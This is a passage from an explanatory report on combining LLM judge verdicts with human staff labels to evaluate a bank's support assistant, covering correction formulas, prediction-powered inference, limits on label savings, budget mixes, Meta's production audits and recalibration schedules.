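The correction formula can improve on staff labels alone, but only with a very good judge. Lee and colleagues derive the condition the judge must meet. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal and it scores an unlimited number of answers, both must be above about 85% when half the answers are good, and above about 88% when three quarters are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test of model answers.

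### Sorting the answers before staff label them

The bank can get much the same benefit by using the judge's verdicts to choose which replies staff label. The judge first scores 1,000 replies, passing 800 and failing 200. Staff then label a random 160 of the passes and 40 of the fails. If they find that 140 of the 160 passes and 10 of the 40 fails are good, the estimated pass rate is 0.80 × 87.5% + 0.20 × 25%, or 75%. The margin of error is about five points, the same as with the best λ, and the bank only has to calculate a weighted average.

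In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. They sorted answers into ten groups by the judge's score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. Using the scores again to correct the estimate reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They recommend starting with proportional sampling, which seems right for most companies.

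A company could also label more answers in the groups where the judge predicts human verdicts poorly, as *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes. But the judge may be confident and wrong. Liu and colleagues found that unequal sampling sometimes increased the error, because the judge's confident scores led them to collect too few labels for answers that people disagreed about. When they used a first round of labels to plan the second, the 95% intervals for the question-answering systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

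### Reusing last month's labels

The correction formula still works when the share of good answers changes, provided that the judge's error rates don't. Suppose 75% of last month's replies were good, and a better help page raises that to 85% this month. The judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 85.3%. Using last month's error rates, the formula correctly gives 85%.

Prediction-powered inference with last month's labels would give only about 78%, because it starts from last month's staff score and adds about half of the change in the judge's score. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. The bank should use prediction-powered inference only when staff have labelled a random sample of the replies it wants to measure. If it has only old labels, the correction formula is better, although it relies on the judge's error rates not having changed.

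That assumption is doubtful after any change to the assistant. An improved assistant may stop making obvious mistakes but still make subtle ones, which would lower the judge's specificity even though the judge is the same.

### Sharing error rates between two assistants

The same assumption is especially risky when the bank compares two assistants but has staff labels for only one. Suppose the judge passes 80% of assistant A's replies and 76% of assistant B's. Correcting both rates with the judge's error rates on A's replies gives 75% and 67.5%, so B trails by 7.5 points.

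But B's mistakes may be easier to spot. If the judge's specificity on B's replies is 0.80 instead of 0.60, B's corrected pass rate is (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.733, or 76.4%. B now leads by about 1.4 points, although none of the judge's verdicts have changed.

The correction formula enlarges such errors. About 24% of B's replies are bad, so an error of 0.20 in specificity shifts the expected pass rate by 4.7 points. The formula divides that shift by A's net detection rate of 0.53, giving an error of 8.9 points. The error would be larger with a weaker judge.

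*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case of this with two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler compared them on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key showed which model was actually better. Fiedler estimated the shared error rates from labels on Qwen's answers only.

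On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. These are the differences Fiedler estimated, with 95% intervals for the corrected ones.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction formula, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
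| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

When the correction formula used the same judge error rates for both models, it put the better model far behind, with an interval that excluded the true value. The raw scores were more accurate. Fiedler points to the judges' low specificity on Gemma's answers, but the gap in sensitivity is bigger in his figures. Mistral Large recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's.

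Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference identified the better model, and it overestimated the lead by about nine or ten points. Some of that error may have been due to chance, because Fiedler split the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets only once.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's net detection rate for each model, the difference between the two rates, and the confidence interval for that difference. A clear difference is a good reason not to use the same judge error rates to correct both models' scores, but failing to find one doesn't make shared error rates safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other,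 and the confidence intervals for both gaps excluded a tie.

The bank would have the same difficulty with small samples. Even with 50 bad replies from each assistant, it would miss the difference between specificities of 0.60 and 0.80 about two times in five. It should therefore have staff label some of both assistants' replies and use prediction-powered inference for each assistant. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another approach, which builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of quality and lets those rates differ between groups of outputs.

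A judge's error rate can differ between models because the judge may be less accurate than the models it evaluates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a judge that answers yes-or-no questions and marks other models by whether they agree with it. Suppose each model correctly answers every question the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so it ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

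### Can a company correct the judge without any labels?

Staff labels are expensive, so it would be convenient to estimate a judge's bias from its own verdicts. A common idea for pairwise comparisons is to fit a statistical model in which each verdict depends on the two answers' quality plus a bonus for the more elaborate one, then subtract the bonus.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that a judge's verdicts alone can't separate its bias from the quality of the answers. If elaborate answers keep winning, the judge may be rewarding elaboration, or those answers may be better. A statistical model of the verdicts can assume a larger bonus for elaboration and lower the quality of every elaborate answer by the same amount without changing any of its predictions. In tests on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, collecting 26 times as many comparisons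 added no information about how to divide the judge's preference between quality and bias. A "debiased" result therefore depends on what the analysts assumed beforehand.

A company can measure the bonus by having the judge compare the same content with and without elaboration, as in the earlier test with padded replies. It can also check, on at least ten items with trusted labels, whether the correction brings the judge closer to those labels. Xu and colleagues found that correction helped five cheap judges pick out the best answers but did not help the strongest models they tested, so a company with a strong judge may not need it.

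### The factor-of-two limit

A judge can replace only a limited number of staff labels, however the bank combines the two sets of scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that n staff labels plus any number of judge verdicts are worth at most n / (1 − ρ²) staff labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the staff's. For the bank's judge, ρ² is 1/3, so the bank's 200 staff labels plus the judge's verdicts can be worth at most 300 staff labels.

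Their main theorem applies when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. In that case ρ² is at most 1/2, so to reach a given margin of error, the company would still need at least half as many staff labels as it would without a judge.

For example, suppose an assistant gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 bad answers and makes all its mistakes by failing 100 good ones. Every answer it passes is then right, but half of the 200 it fails are right too. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, each staff label is worth at most 1.8 staff labels used without the judge.

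The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Staff and the judge both give pass-or-fail verdicts. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- Staff label a random sample of the answers.
- The estimate is correct on average and doesn't use the content of a question to predict where the judge will be wrong.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, so that it makes sense to compare the judge's accuracy with the model's.

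In tests on exam questions and MT-Bench, pass-or-fail verdicts from judge models cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when strong models judged a much weaker one, and the reduction was often far smaller. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem's limit also applies to any newer judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

The bank's judge already meets that condition, since it is right 85% of the time and the assistant only 75%. It makes 0.6 times as many mistakes as the assistant, so a more general version of the theorem puts the limit at 2 / 0.6, or about 3.3. Its actual maximum is only 1.5, so a judge that isn't bound by the factor-of-two limit may still produce only a small saving. If the assistant improved until 95% of its replies were good and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the maximum would fall to about 1.2.

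The judge would also add little on some preference data. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. If wins were evenly split and the judge's errors were symmetrical, adding the judge's scores would make each human label worth at most about 1.16 human labels used alone.

### Ways around the limit

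Dorner and colleagues point out that larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than answering. This could well be true of the bank's narrower criteria, since checking a date against a tracking record is easier than handling a whole conversation. If 90% of replies give the right date and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.98, each staff label could be worth up to about five labels used without the judge. A company with plenty of data for the task could also train a specialised judge.

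Adding more judges is unlikely to help much. In Li, Yu and Li's *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a panel of 32 judges was equivalent to only about two independent votes by one measure, roughly the same as the panel of nine described earlier. Replacing one or two strong but redundant judges with more varied ones raised small panels' accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points.

Choosing more carefully which answers to label can also help. If a company sorts answers into groups before labelling them, Dorner and colleagues' limit still applies within each group. In their tests, the judge rarely more than doubled the value of labels compared with ordinary sampling from sorted groups. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to rankings in which earlier human preferences determine which models people compare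 next.

A company that only wants to know whether an update has made a model worse can skip the answers that didn't change. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses human labels only where the old and new versions disagree. If they give the same answer to 900 of 1,000 questions, only the other 100 can affect the difference in their scores. A judge model can suggest which of those 100 to label first. A bad judge wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result, as long as every disagreement has some chance of being selected. This method suits short answers and fixed choices, such as whether to offer a replacement card. Two versions of a support assistant will rarely write exactly the same reply, so for open-ended answers the bank would first need a reliable way to decide which differences in wording don't matter.

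## What each method costs and how to divide the work

The bank needs some staff labels no matter how it uses its judge model, so it has to decide how many to pay for and how many judge calls to add. Both staff labels and judge calls have costs beyond the price of each verdict.

| | Staff evaluation | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Before scoring | Writing the rubric and training raters | Writing and testing the prompt, with labels for tuning; a specialised judge also needs training data and computing time |
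| Scoring | Minutes or hours per answer | One or more calls per answer |
| Checking | Double scoring and settling disputes | Calibration labels from staff |
| Next version of the assistant | Another round of scoring | Another round of calls, and usually new labels |

### Staff time

The time an answer takes depends mostly on how much the rater has to read. *Qistas* allows a little over two minutes per judgement. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) report that clinicians took an average of ten minutes to score one summary of a patient's records. Raters need even more time for work that would take a professional hours to produce. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI recruited outside professionals to compare models' slide decks, spreadsheets and other work with a human expert's, and each comparison took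 over an hour. They made nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks. At $90 an hour, those 1,980 comparisons would cost about $178,000 per model, though less if the graders ranked several pieces of work together.

Resolving disagreements between human scorers can add about half to the scoring time. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao et al., 2024), three experts checked whether three coding agents had met 365 requirements in 55 software tasks. The scoring took the experts an estimated 58 hours in total. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the verdicts, and reaching a consensus took another 28.5 hours.

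The cost of training raters is easy to leave out of the budget. If four raters each spend four hours learning a rubric, the 16 hours cost $1,440 at the same rate of $90 an hour, as much as 160 six-minute labels.

The company pays for scoring again with each new version of the assistant. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decision-making that relies on expert evaluators, notes that as the organisation loses access to the experts, adding newer models gradually becomes infeasible without repeating the whole study. A bank can keep its own staff on scoring for longer, although their managers may want them back at their usual work.

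### Judge calls and set-up

Zhuge and colleagues gave the same checking job to a judge model that could open the coding agents' files and look for evidence. The model finished in about two hours and cost $30.58 in fees, or roughly three cents per verdict. They put the human cost at $1,297.50, assuming an AI expert could be hired for $15 an hour. At $90 an hour, it would have been $7,785.

The low wage understates the saving, but the comparison also overstates it in two ways. It compares the judge model with three people plus their discussions, and it leaves out the work of building the judge. One evaluator working alone would have taken about 19 hours and cost $290 at $15 an hour, which would reduce the saving from 98% to 89%.

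A simpler judge that couldn't select its own evidence cost almost as much, $29.63, because it read more text for each question. It matched the experts' consensus on 60% to 84% of requirements, depending on the coding agent and the material supplied, compared with 84% to 92% for the judge that could search. A survey with the same title, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), covers a broader group of judges that reach verdicts through explicit checking steps.

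For the clinical summaries, Croxford and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost five cents per evaluation. It agreed well with seven physicians. The intraclass correlation (a measure of how closely raters' scores match) was 0.82 between the median of seven runs of the judge and the physicians' median score. A hospital that wanted the same reliability should therefore budget for seven calls per evaluation, or about 35 cents, which is still far less than the cost of ten minutes of a physician's time.

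Spending more on the judge didn't always help. A group of models that discussed each summary cost substantially more than o3-mini alone and agreed less well with the physicians (0.77). Training raised the agreement of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 0.33 to 0.56, but the larger Mixtral 8×22B gained very little from more than 24 hours of training.

The training examples for a specialised judge cost extra. Zhu and colleagues spent about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements for JudgeLM, or four cents each. The same number of staff labels at $9 each would have cost $900,000.

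Judge fees can still matter when each call involves a lot of text or a study needs many calls. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what judge models need to see, stopped using Claude Sonnet 5 as its fourth judge because of the cost.

For a prompted judge that scores short replies, calibration labels will probably be the largest cost. Two hundred labels at $9 each cost $1,800, which would pay for 90,000 judge calls at two cents each. Less accurate judges need more labels. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for how many labels are needed to guarantee that the correction formula reduces bias. For judges that are equally accurate on good and bad answers, that number is about 11 times as large at 60% accuracy as at 90%.

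### The best mix for a fixed budget

Suppose a staff label takes six minutes at $90 an hour, so it costs $9, and a judge call costs $0.02. The judge is the one from the 100-answer table, whose verdicts have a squared correlation (ρ²) of 1/3 with the staff's. These prices are invented, but their ratio is similar to Croxford and colleagues' if a physician's time also costs $90 an hour.

The judge scores N answers, and staff label a random fraction p of them. With the combined estimator described earlier, which weights the judge's verdicts by how well they predict the staff's, the variance of the estimated pass rate is:

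variance = (σ² / N) × [ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/p]

Here σ² is the variance of the staff's verdicts. The judge can predict a share ρ² of that variation, so all N answers help to measure it. Only the labelled answers help with the rest. The total cost is:

cost = N × (9p + 0.02)

With a fixed budget, a larger p means fewer judged answers. Substituting the N that the budget allows into the variance formula leaves two terms that depend on p:

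9ρ²p + 0.02(1 − ρ²)/p

The first term rises with p and the second falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

p = √[(0.02 / 9) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²] = √(0.00222 × 2) = 1/15

The bank should therefore have the judge score 15 answers for every one that staff label, including the labelled one. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the general version of this rule.

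One staff label and 15 judge verdicts together cost $9.30, so $2,000 buys 215 labels and 3,225 verdicts. The expression in square brackets equals 10.33, and dividing 3,225 by it shows that this combination is as precise as about 312 staff labels alone. Without the judge, $2,000 would buy 222 labels. At a 75% pass rate, adding the judge narrows the 95% margin of error from 5.7 percentage points to 4.8.

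The exact ratio of judged answers to labels isn't critical. With five judged answers per label, the same money buys the precision of 300 labels, and with 50 it buys the precision of 297. Weighting the judge's verdicts matters more. If the bank counted each pass as 1 and each fail as 0 without weighting them, even the best mix would give the precision of only 265 labels.

A cheaper judge wouldn't help much either. Even with unlimited free judge calls, the bank would still need 1 − ρ², or two thirds, of the labels (148 instead of 222), by the limit described earlier. Halving the price of a call would make the $2,000 worth 318 labels instead of 312. A judge that costs ten times as much but has a ρ² of 0.6 would make it worth 397.

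With the original prices, the best mix changes with ρ² as follows:

| ρ² | Judged answers per staff label | $2,000 is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 11 | 265 labels |
| 0.33 | 15 | 312 labels |
| 0.60 | 26 | 497 labels |
| 0.83 | 47 | 1,072 labels |

A ρ² of 0.83 is possible when the criteria are objective. *MKA* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, compared a judge model with three domain experts on items such as computed values and required fields. The kappa between judge and experts was 0.91, which corresponds to a ρ² of about 0.83 because they passed almost the same share of items. The experts agreed with one another almost perfectly. A bank might get a similar result on delivery dates, but probably not on tone.

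At the other extreme, *The RAT* (2026) added many verdicts from GPT-4o-mini to 200 human-labelled samples in a test of question-answering systems. The judge marked so many wrong answers as correct that even a large number of its verdicts couldn't replace a modest number of human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, based on simulations, and advises dropping the judge if ρ² is below about 0.2. The bank's judge falls between these limits, so it's worth both using and improving.

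A company still has to buy labels even if its judge has high agreement. In the same simulations, which included judges biased towards one of the systems being compared, a judge could have a kappa of 0.81 and a test on its scores alone would still find a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of set-up. The mix can match the precision of 222 staff labels for about $1,423, which saves $577. If the bank first spends $900 on 100 labels for tuning and $900 on ten hours of work on the prompt, the judge starts to save money overall in the fourth evaluation of that size. A company that evaluates its assistant once a year should probably have staff score the answers.

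### Meta's production study

A company can also improve its labels by having a person and a judge model score the same conversations. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta does this for agents that answer customers on behalf of other businesses.

The evaluation assesses whether the agent completed the customer's task and, if not, why. If the agent had the information it needed but failed, the failure is a "model-capability gap", which Meta can fix. If the business never supplied the information, it is a "knowledge-coverage gap", which Meta has to ask the business to fix. Each judge model answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent followed the business's procedure, and fixed rules combine the answers into an overall result.

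Meta's review process has four steps:

1. The judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. The reviewer doesn't see the judge's verdict, which reduces the risk of simply accepting it.
2. If the two labels match, that label stands.
3. If they differ, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides.
4. Top annotators audit a sample of those decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.

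Luo and Gao work at Meta but don't say whether the reviewers were employees, so their study may not strictly be an example of staff evaluation.

They report results for two agents. Precision is the share of conversations labelled as completed in which the task really was completed. The last column is derived from the other three and doesn't appear in their results.

| Agent | Labels from | Precision | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Net detection rate |
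|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Judge only | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% | 0.40 |
| A | Human only | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% | 0.38 |
| A | Combined | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% | 0.62 |
| B | Judge only | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 0.46 |
| B | Human only | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 0.36 |
| B | Combined | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% | 0.57 |

The combined process did best on every measure. The weaknesses of the judge and the reviewers varied by agent. With Agent A, the judge missed nearly half of the completed tasks, while the reviewers accepted too many failures. With Agent B, the reviewers missed more of the completed tasks.

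Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals or significance tests, and they warn that their results don't establish statistical superiority. The samples may have been small. Agent A's percentages exactly fit 78 conversations, with the task completed in 26, although a multiple of 78 would fit too. If there were only 78, the combined process would have labelled 64 correctly and the judge alone 59.

The study also didn't test two human reviewers with the same escalation process, so some of the improvement may have come from the stronger reviewer who settled the disputes, not from the judge.

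This process costs more than having one person label each conversation, because it adds a second review whenever the judge and the first reviewer disagree. On Agent A's conversations, the judge was wrong on 24.4% and the reviewers on 32.1%. When both are wrong, their shared label stands, so both were wrong on at most 17.9%, the combined process's error rate. They must therefore have disagreed on at least 24.4 + 32.1 − 2 × 17.9 = 20.7%. At $9 per review, that would raise the cost of a label from $9 to at least $10.86, before judge fees and audits. A bank might accept this for labels it will use to calibrate a judge, since errors in those labels affect every later result.

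### A judge that detected nothing

Meta's judge models had been in production for more than a year before anyone compared their overall results with audited labels from live conversations. Their net detection rate for model-capability gaps was −0.022, so their verdicts were essentially useless for telling whether the model being judged had failed. Luo and Gao write that the measures of individual components had all looked acceptable and that human reviewers had been making up for the judges' errors.

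| Audit | Model-capability gaps | Knowledge-coverage gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, first audit | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Judge, second audit | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Judge, third audit | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Judge, final audit | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human reviewers, final audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

At the first audit, the judge's scores wouldn't have shown any of a real ten-point fall in model failures. At the final audit, they would have shown it as a fall of about 5.5 points, if the judge's error rates stayed the same.

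The judge ended up slightly worse than the reviewers on model failures and better on missing business information. Luo and Gao suggest that checking a business's records systematically may suit automation. They caution that the differences have no confidence intervals and that the ranking changed between samples and over time.

The cause of the improvement is unclear because Meta revised its guidelines, released new judges, trained reviewers and changed the audit samples during the same period. The reviewers also improved, by 0.11 to 0.16 over four and a half months in one continuous series for Agent A. Tests every two weeks on conversations with known labels led to more than 70 reviewer reassignments. On one product, an investigation raised the share of knowledge gaps that reviewers caught from 24% to 81%.

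Over the next ten weeks, most readings hardly changed, and the judge lost about two fifths of its earlier gain on knowledge gaps. The reviewers' labels also came to match the audit labels completely. Luo and Gao treat this as a sign that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers, not that the reviewers had become perfect. If a bank's auditors never disagree with its staff, the bank should suspect the same problem.

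The whole study is also limited because experts revised some of the reference labels during disputes and all the data come from one company. Luo and Gao conclude that the method was useful in operation, not that it is better than human evaluation or other ways of using a judge.

### How common each method is

Between July and October 2025, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build AI agents. Of the 31 respondents with agents in production or pilot use who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% used human checking, 52% used judge models and 42% used rule-based checks. Respondents could choose more than one method, and 39% used both people and judge models, so about three quarters of those with a judge model also had people checking.

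Of the 31 respondents, 74% used human evaluation. The abstract says they "depend primarily" on it, but the question allowed several answers and didn't establish which method they relied on most. "Human" included outside experts and end users as well as operators, so 74% isn't the share that used staff evaluation. The Wilson intervals run from 57% to 86% for human evaluation and from 35% to 68% for judge models. The true uncertainty is larger because the researchers recruited respondents through their own networks and events.

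In their 20 case studies, every team that used a judge model combined it with human review. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and the team sent experts the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. One of these teams had built an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval.

### Which answers staff should score

The best way to choose answers for staff depends on whether the bank wants to estimate a pass rate or catch individual mistakes.

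| Send staff the answers | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On which the judge has low confidence | Finding likely errors with few labels | Misses confident mistakes |
| On which judges or raters disagree | Settling unclear cases | Misses shared mistakes |
| In a random sample | Measuring the pass rate and the judge's errors | Finds few rare failures |
| With serious consequences | Preventing expensive harm | Says little about ordinary answers |

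**Low confidence.** Staff can calibrate a confidence threshold by labelling a random sample of the replies where the judge's confidence is above it. Suppose the judge is at least 90% confident in 700 of 1,000 replies, and staff check 100 of those and find three wrong verdicts. The Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 1% to 8.5%. If the bank can accept at most 5%, it needs to check more replies or raise the threshold. *Trust or Escalate* by Jung, Brahman and Choi develops a formal version that guarantees a level of agreement with people.

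Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, when estimating a pass rate, the chance of labelling a reply should rise with the square root of the judge's expected squared error. If the judge gives accurate probabilities, staff should label a reply with a 50% chance of being good about 2.3 times as often as one with a 95% chance. The most uncertain replies may all need labels, but every reply must have some chance of selection. The bank then gives more weight to labelled replies that were less likely to be selected, because otherwise its estimate would be biased towards the uncertain ones.

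The benefit may be small. In one test, this method reached a given precision for about 40% of the usual cost, but the expensive rater was Gemini 1.5 Flash, not a person. On a question-answering test with human labels, it did only slightly better than random selection. Kim calculates that giving a larger share of the labels to the types of answer that the judge predicts poorly reduces the number of labels needed by up to 12.9% when ρ² is 0.8 for one type and 0.1 for another, but by only about 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

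**Disagreement.** Comparing a judge model with a human reviewer, as Meta does, requires a person to label everything in the sample first. Comparing two judge models is much cheaper, but their agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is right. Li and colleagues found that judge models often make the same mistakes. People may also have good reasons to disagree about an answer even when every judge model gives the same verdict, particularly when they are judging tone.

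**Random audits** are the only way in the table to find mistakes that nobody expected, so the bank should keep them even if it also uses another rule. If 5% of the judge's confident verdicts are wrong, checking 60 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake and would cost $540.

Some replies deserve a human check even when the judge model's confidence is high, because a mistake would be expensive. If staff would catch any mistake, a $9 check pays for itself when the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of that error exceeds $9. At a 1% chance of error, the mistake would have to cost more than $900, such as a wrongly promised refund on a large purchase. Staff have to check the reply before it is sent, so the customer waits longer.

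A bank can combine these rules, but only the random sample should count towards the pass rate unless the bank reweights the other replies.

### When to calibrate again

Luo and Gao recommend remeasuring the net detection rate after a change to the product, the mix of conversations, the guidelines, the process that produces reference labels, or the judge's prompt or model. The bank doesn't need to buy a full set of new labels each time.

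| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Judge's model or prompt | Rerun the judge on stored answers with staff labels that played no part in tuning |
| Assistant, help pages or mix of enquiries | Have staff label a new random sample |
| Rubric | Have staff rescore stored answers on the changed metric, then rerun the judge |
| Raters or the way they settle disputes | Mix old answers into the next batch and see whether their scores move |

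Rerunning the judge on 200 stored answers costs $4, so the bank can do it whenever the provider updates the model. But the bank needs fresh answers to check whether the judge scores a new assistant accurately. Specialised judges also need this check, since Singh and colleagues found that such judges can lose accuracy on newer models' answers and on unfamiliar questions.

A small regular audit can catch changes that nobody notices at the time, such as customers starting to ask about a new type of card. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 human labels for each system being compared, which would cost the bank $270 a week for one assistant. If the judge agrees with staff about 85% of the time, 30 labels give a margin of about 13 points, so one week's audit would reveal only a large fall in agreement. Combining four weeks of labels reduces the margin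 to about six points.

The bank should also recalibrate early if the judge's pass rate changes sharply without a known cause, if staff start overturning more of its verdicts, or if the correction formula gives an impossible pass rate. The staff may be wrong rather than the judge, so the bank should check both sets of labels against the evidence before changing the judge.
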